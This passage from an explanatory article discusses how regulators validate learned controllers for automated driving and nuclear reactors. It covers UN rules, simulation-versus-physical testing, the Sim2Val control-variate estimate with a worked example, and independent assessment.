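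Neither set of rules automatically became law everywhere in June. One is a global technical regulation, which each country must put into effect through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

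Earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing simulated and physical tests, and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also checks simulated results against physical tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that such a test does not show that a car's perception is reliable. They also say it is still unresolved which physical comparisons are enough for a given safety claim, and how far the results apply beyond the conditions tested.

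### Nuclear regulators on AI

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint paper setting out broad principles for AI in nuclear applications. They advised companies to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. A program that suggests maintenance dates, for example, needs less scrutiny than one that moves control rods.

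They also advised designing the plant to stay safe if the AI fails, partly because the probability of such a failure is hard to estimate. A safety argument for such a plant depends less on simulated tests of the controller. If an independent shutdown system can handle any command the network sends, engineers mainly have to show that the shutdown system works. They still have to check that the network can't cause an accident faster than the shutdown system can respond, or trigger shutdowns so often that they become a hazard. The remote experiment on Purdue's reactor followed the same approach.

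The joint paper does not specify how accurate a simulator would have to be to justify approving a learned controller. The usual validation of reactor codes covers known accidents, but not the unfamiliar actions a learned controller might take.

### How much simulation should count

Developers' main argument for simulation is that road tests would take too many miles to cover rare accidents. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that software changes can require new evidence, and that test drives expose the public to the failures they are meant to find. Track tests are safer, but a team may manage only a few dozen runs a day. One interviewee in the study by Song and colleagues expected companies to rely less on records of safe use as scenario-based testing matures.

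Critics argue that a simulator can test only what its developers put into it. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, said that "the true test of these systems will come from operational experience". In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), he describes the UN rules as the start of a regulatory framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

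Part of this dispute is a question of measurement, because paired tests can show how many real tests a simulator replaces. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val that combines the two kinds of result using control variates, a standard statistical technique. Suppose a tester runs n tests both in simulation and on a real car, and a much larger number in simulation alone. The estimated real failure rate is

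r̂ = rₙ + β(s − sₙ)

Here rₙ and sₙ are the real and simulated failure rates in the n paired tests, s is the failure rate in all simulated runs, and β is a constant fitted to the paired results. If the paired tests happen to be easier than usual, sₙ is lower than s and the formula raises the estimate. With the best β and unlimited simulated runs, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the real tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results.

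In the invented table of 1,000 paired tests, simulation and reality agreed 97% of the time, but ρ is only about 0.66, so the tester would still need about 57% as many real tests as without a simulator. If ρ were 0.99, the figure would be 2%. For a controller that fails once in a million runs, estimating the failure rate with a 10% error takes 100 million real runs without a simulator, and would still take 2 million even with a simulator whose ρ is 0.99.

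This supports the critics' demand for physical tests, since no one can know ρ without them. It also supports the developers, because running 2 million dangerous tests on real cars is not feasible. The remaining options are to make a weaker claim about the failure rate or to add assumptions about where the simulator is accurate. An assessor can examine those assumptions only if the manufacturer states them.

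Critics also want someone other than the developer to evaluate the controller. A manufacturer often builds the simulator, chooses the scenarios and reports the results, so it can overlook a weakness at every step without intending to mislead. One engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues said that companies rarely publish comparable results or even describe their test procedures, so outsiders can't compare their systems. But manufacturers have legitimate reasons to protect their designs, and an outside laboratory may not understand a complicated simulator well enough to use it properly.

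An independent assessor could check a manufacturer's simulations without seeing its software. The assessor would choose a set of track tests, ask the manufacturer to predict the results in simulation and only then run the real car. The first phase of the EBR-II benchmark worked in a similar way. If the assessor chose closed lanes with unfamiliar arrangements of cones, the predictions would also show whether the manufacturer knew where its software would fail.

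Monitoring after approval can find failures that both kinds of test missed, but the public is at risk until it does. Waymo's closed-lane failures were discovered without a reported injury, and the company could take its cars off the freeway while it worked on a fix. A reactor operator can't assume that a learned controller's first failure will be as mild, so independent safety systems have to limit the damage from the start.
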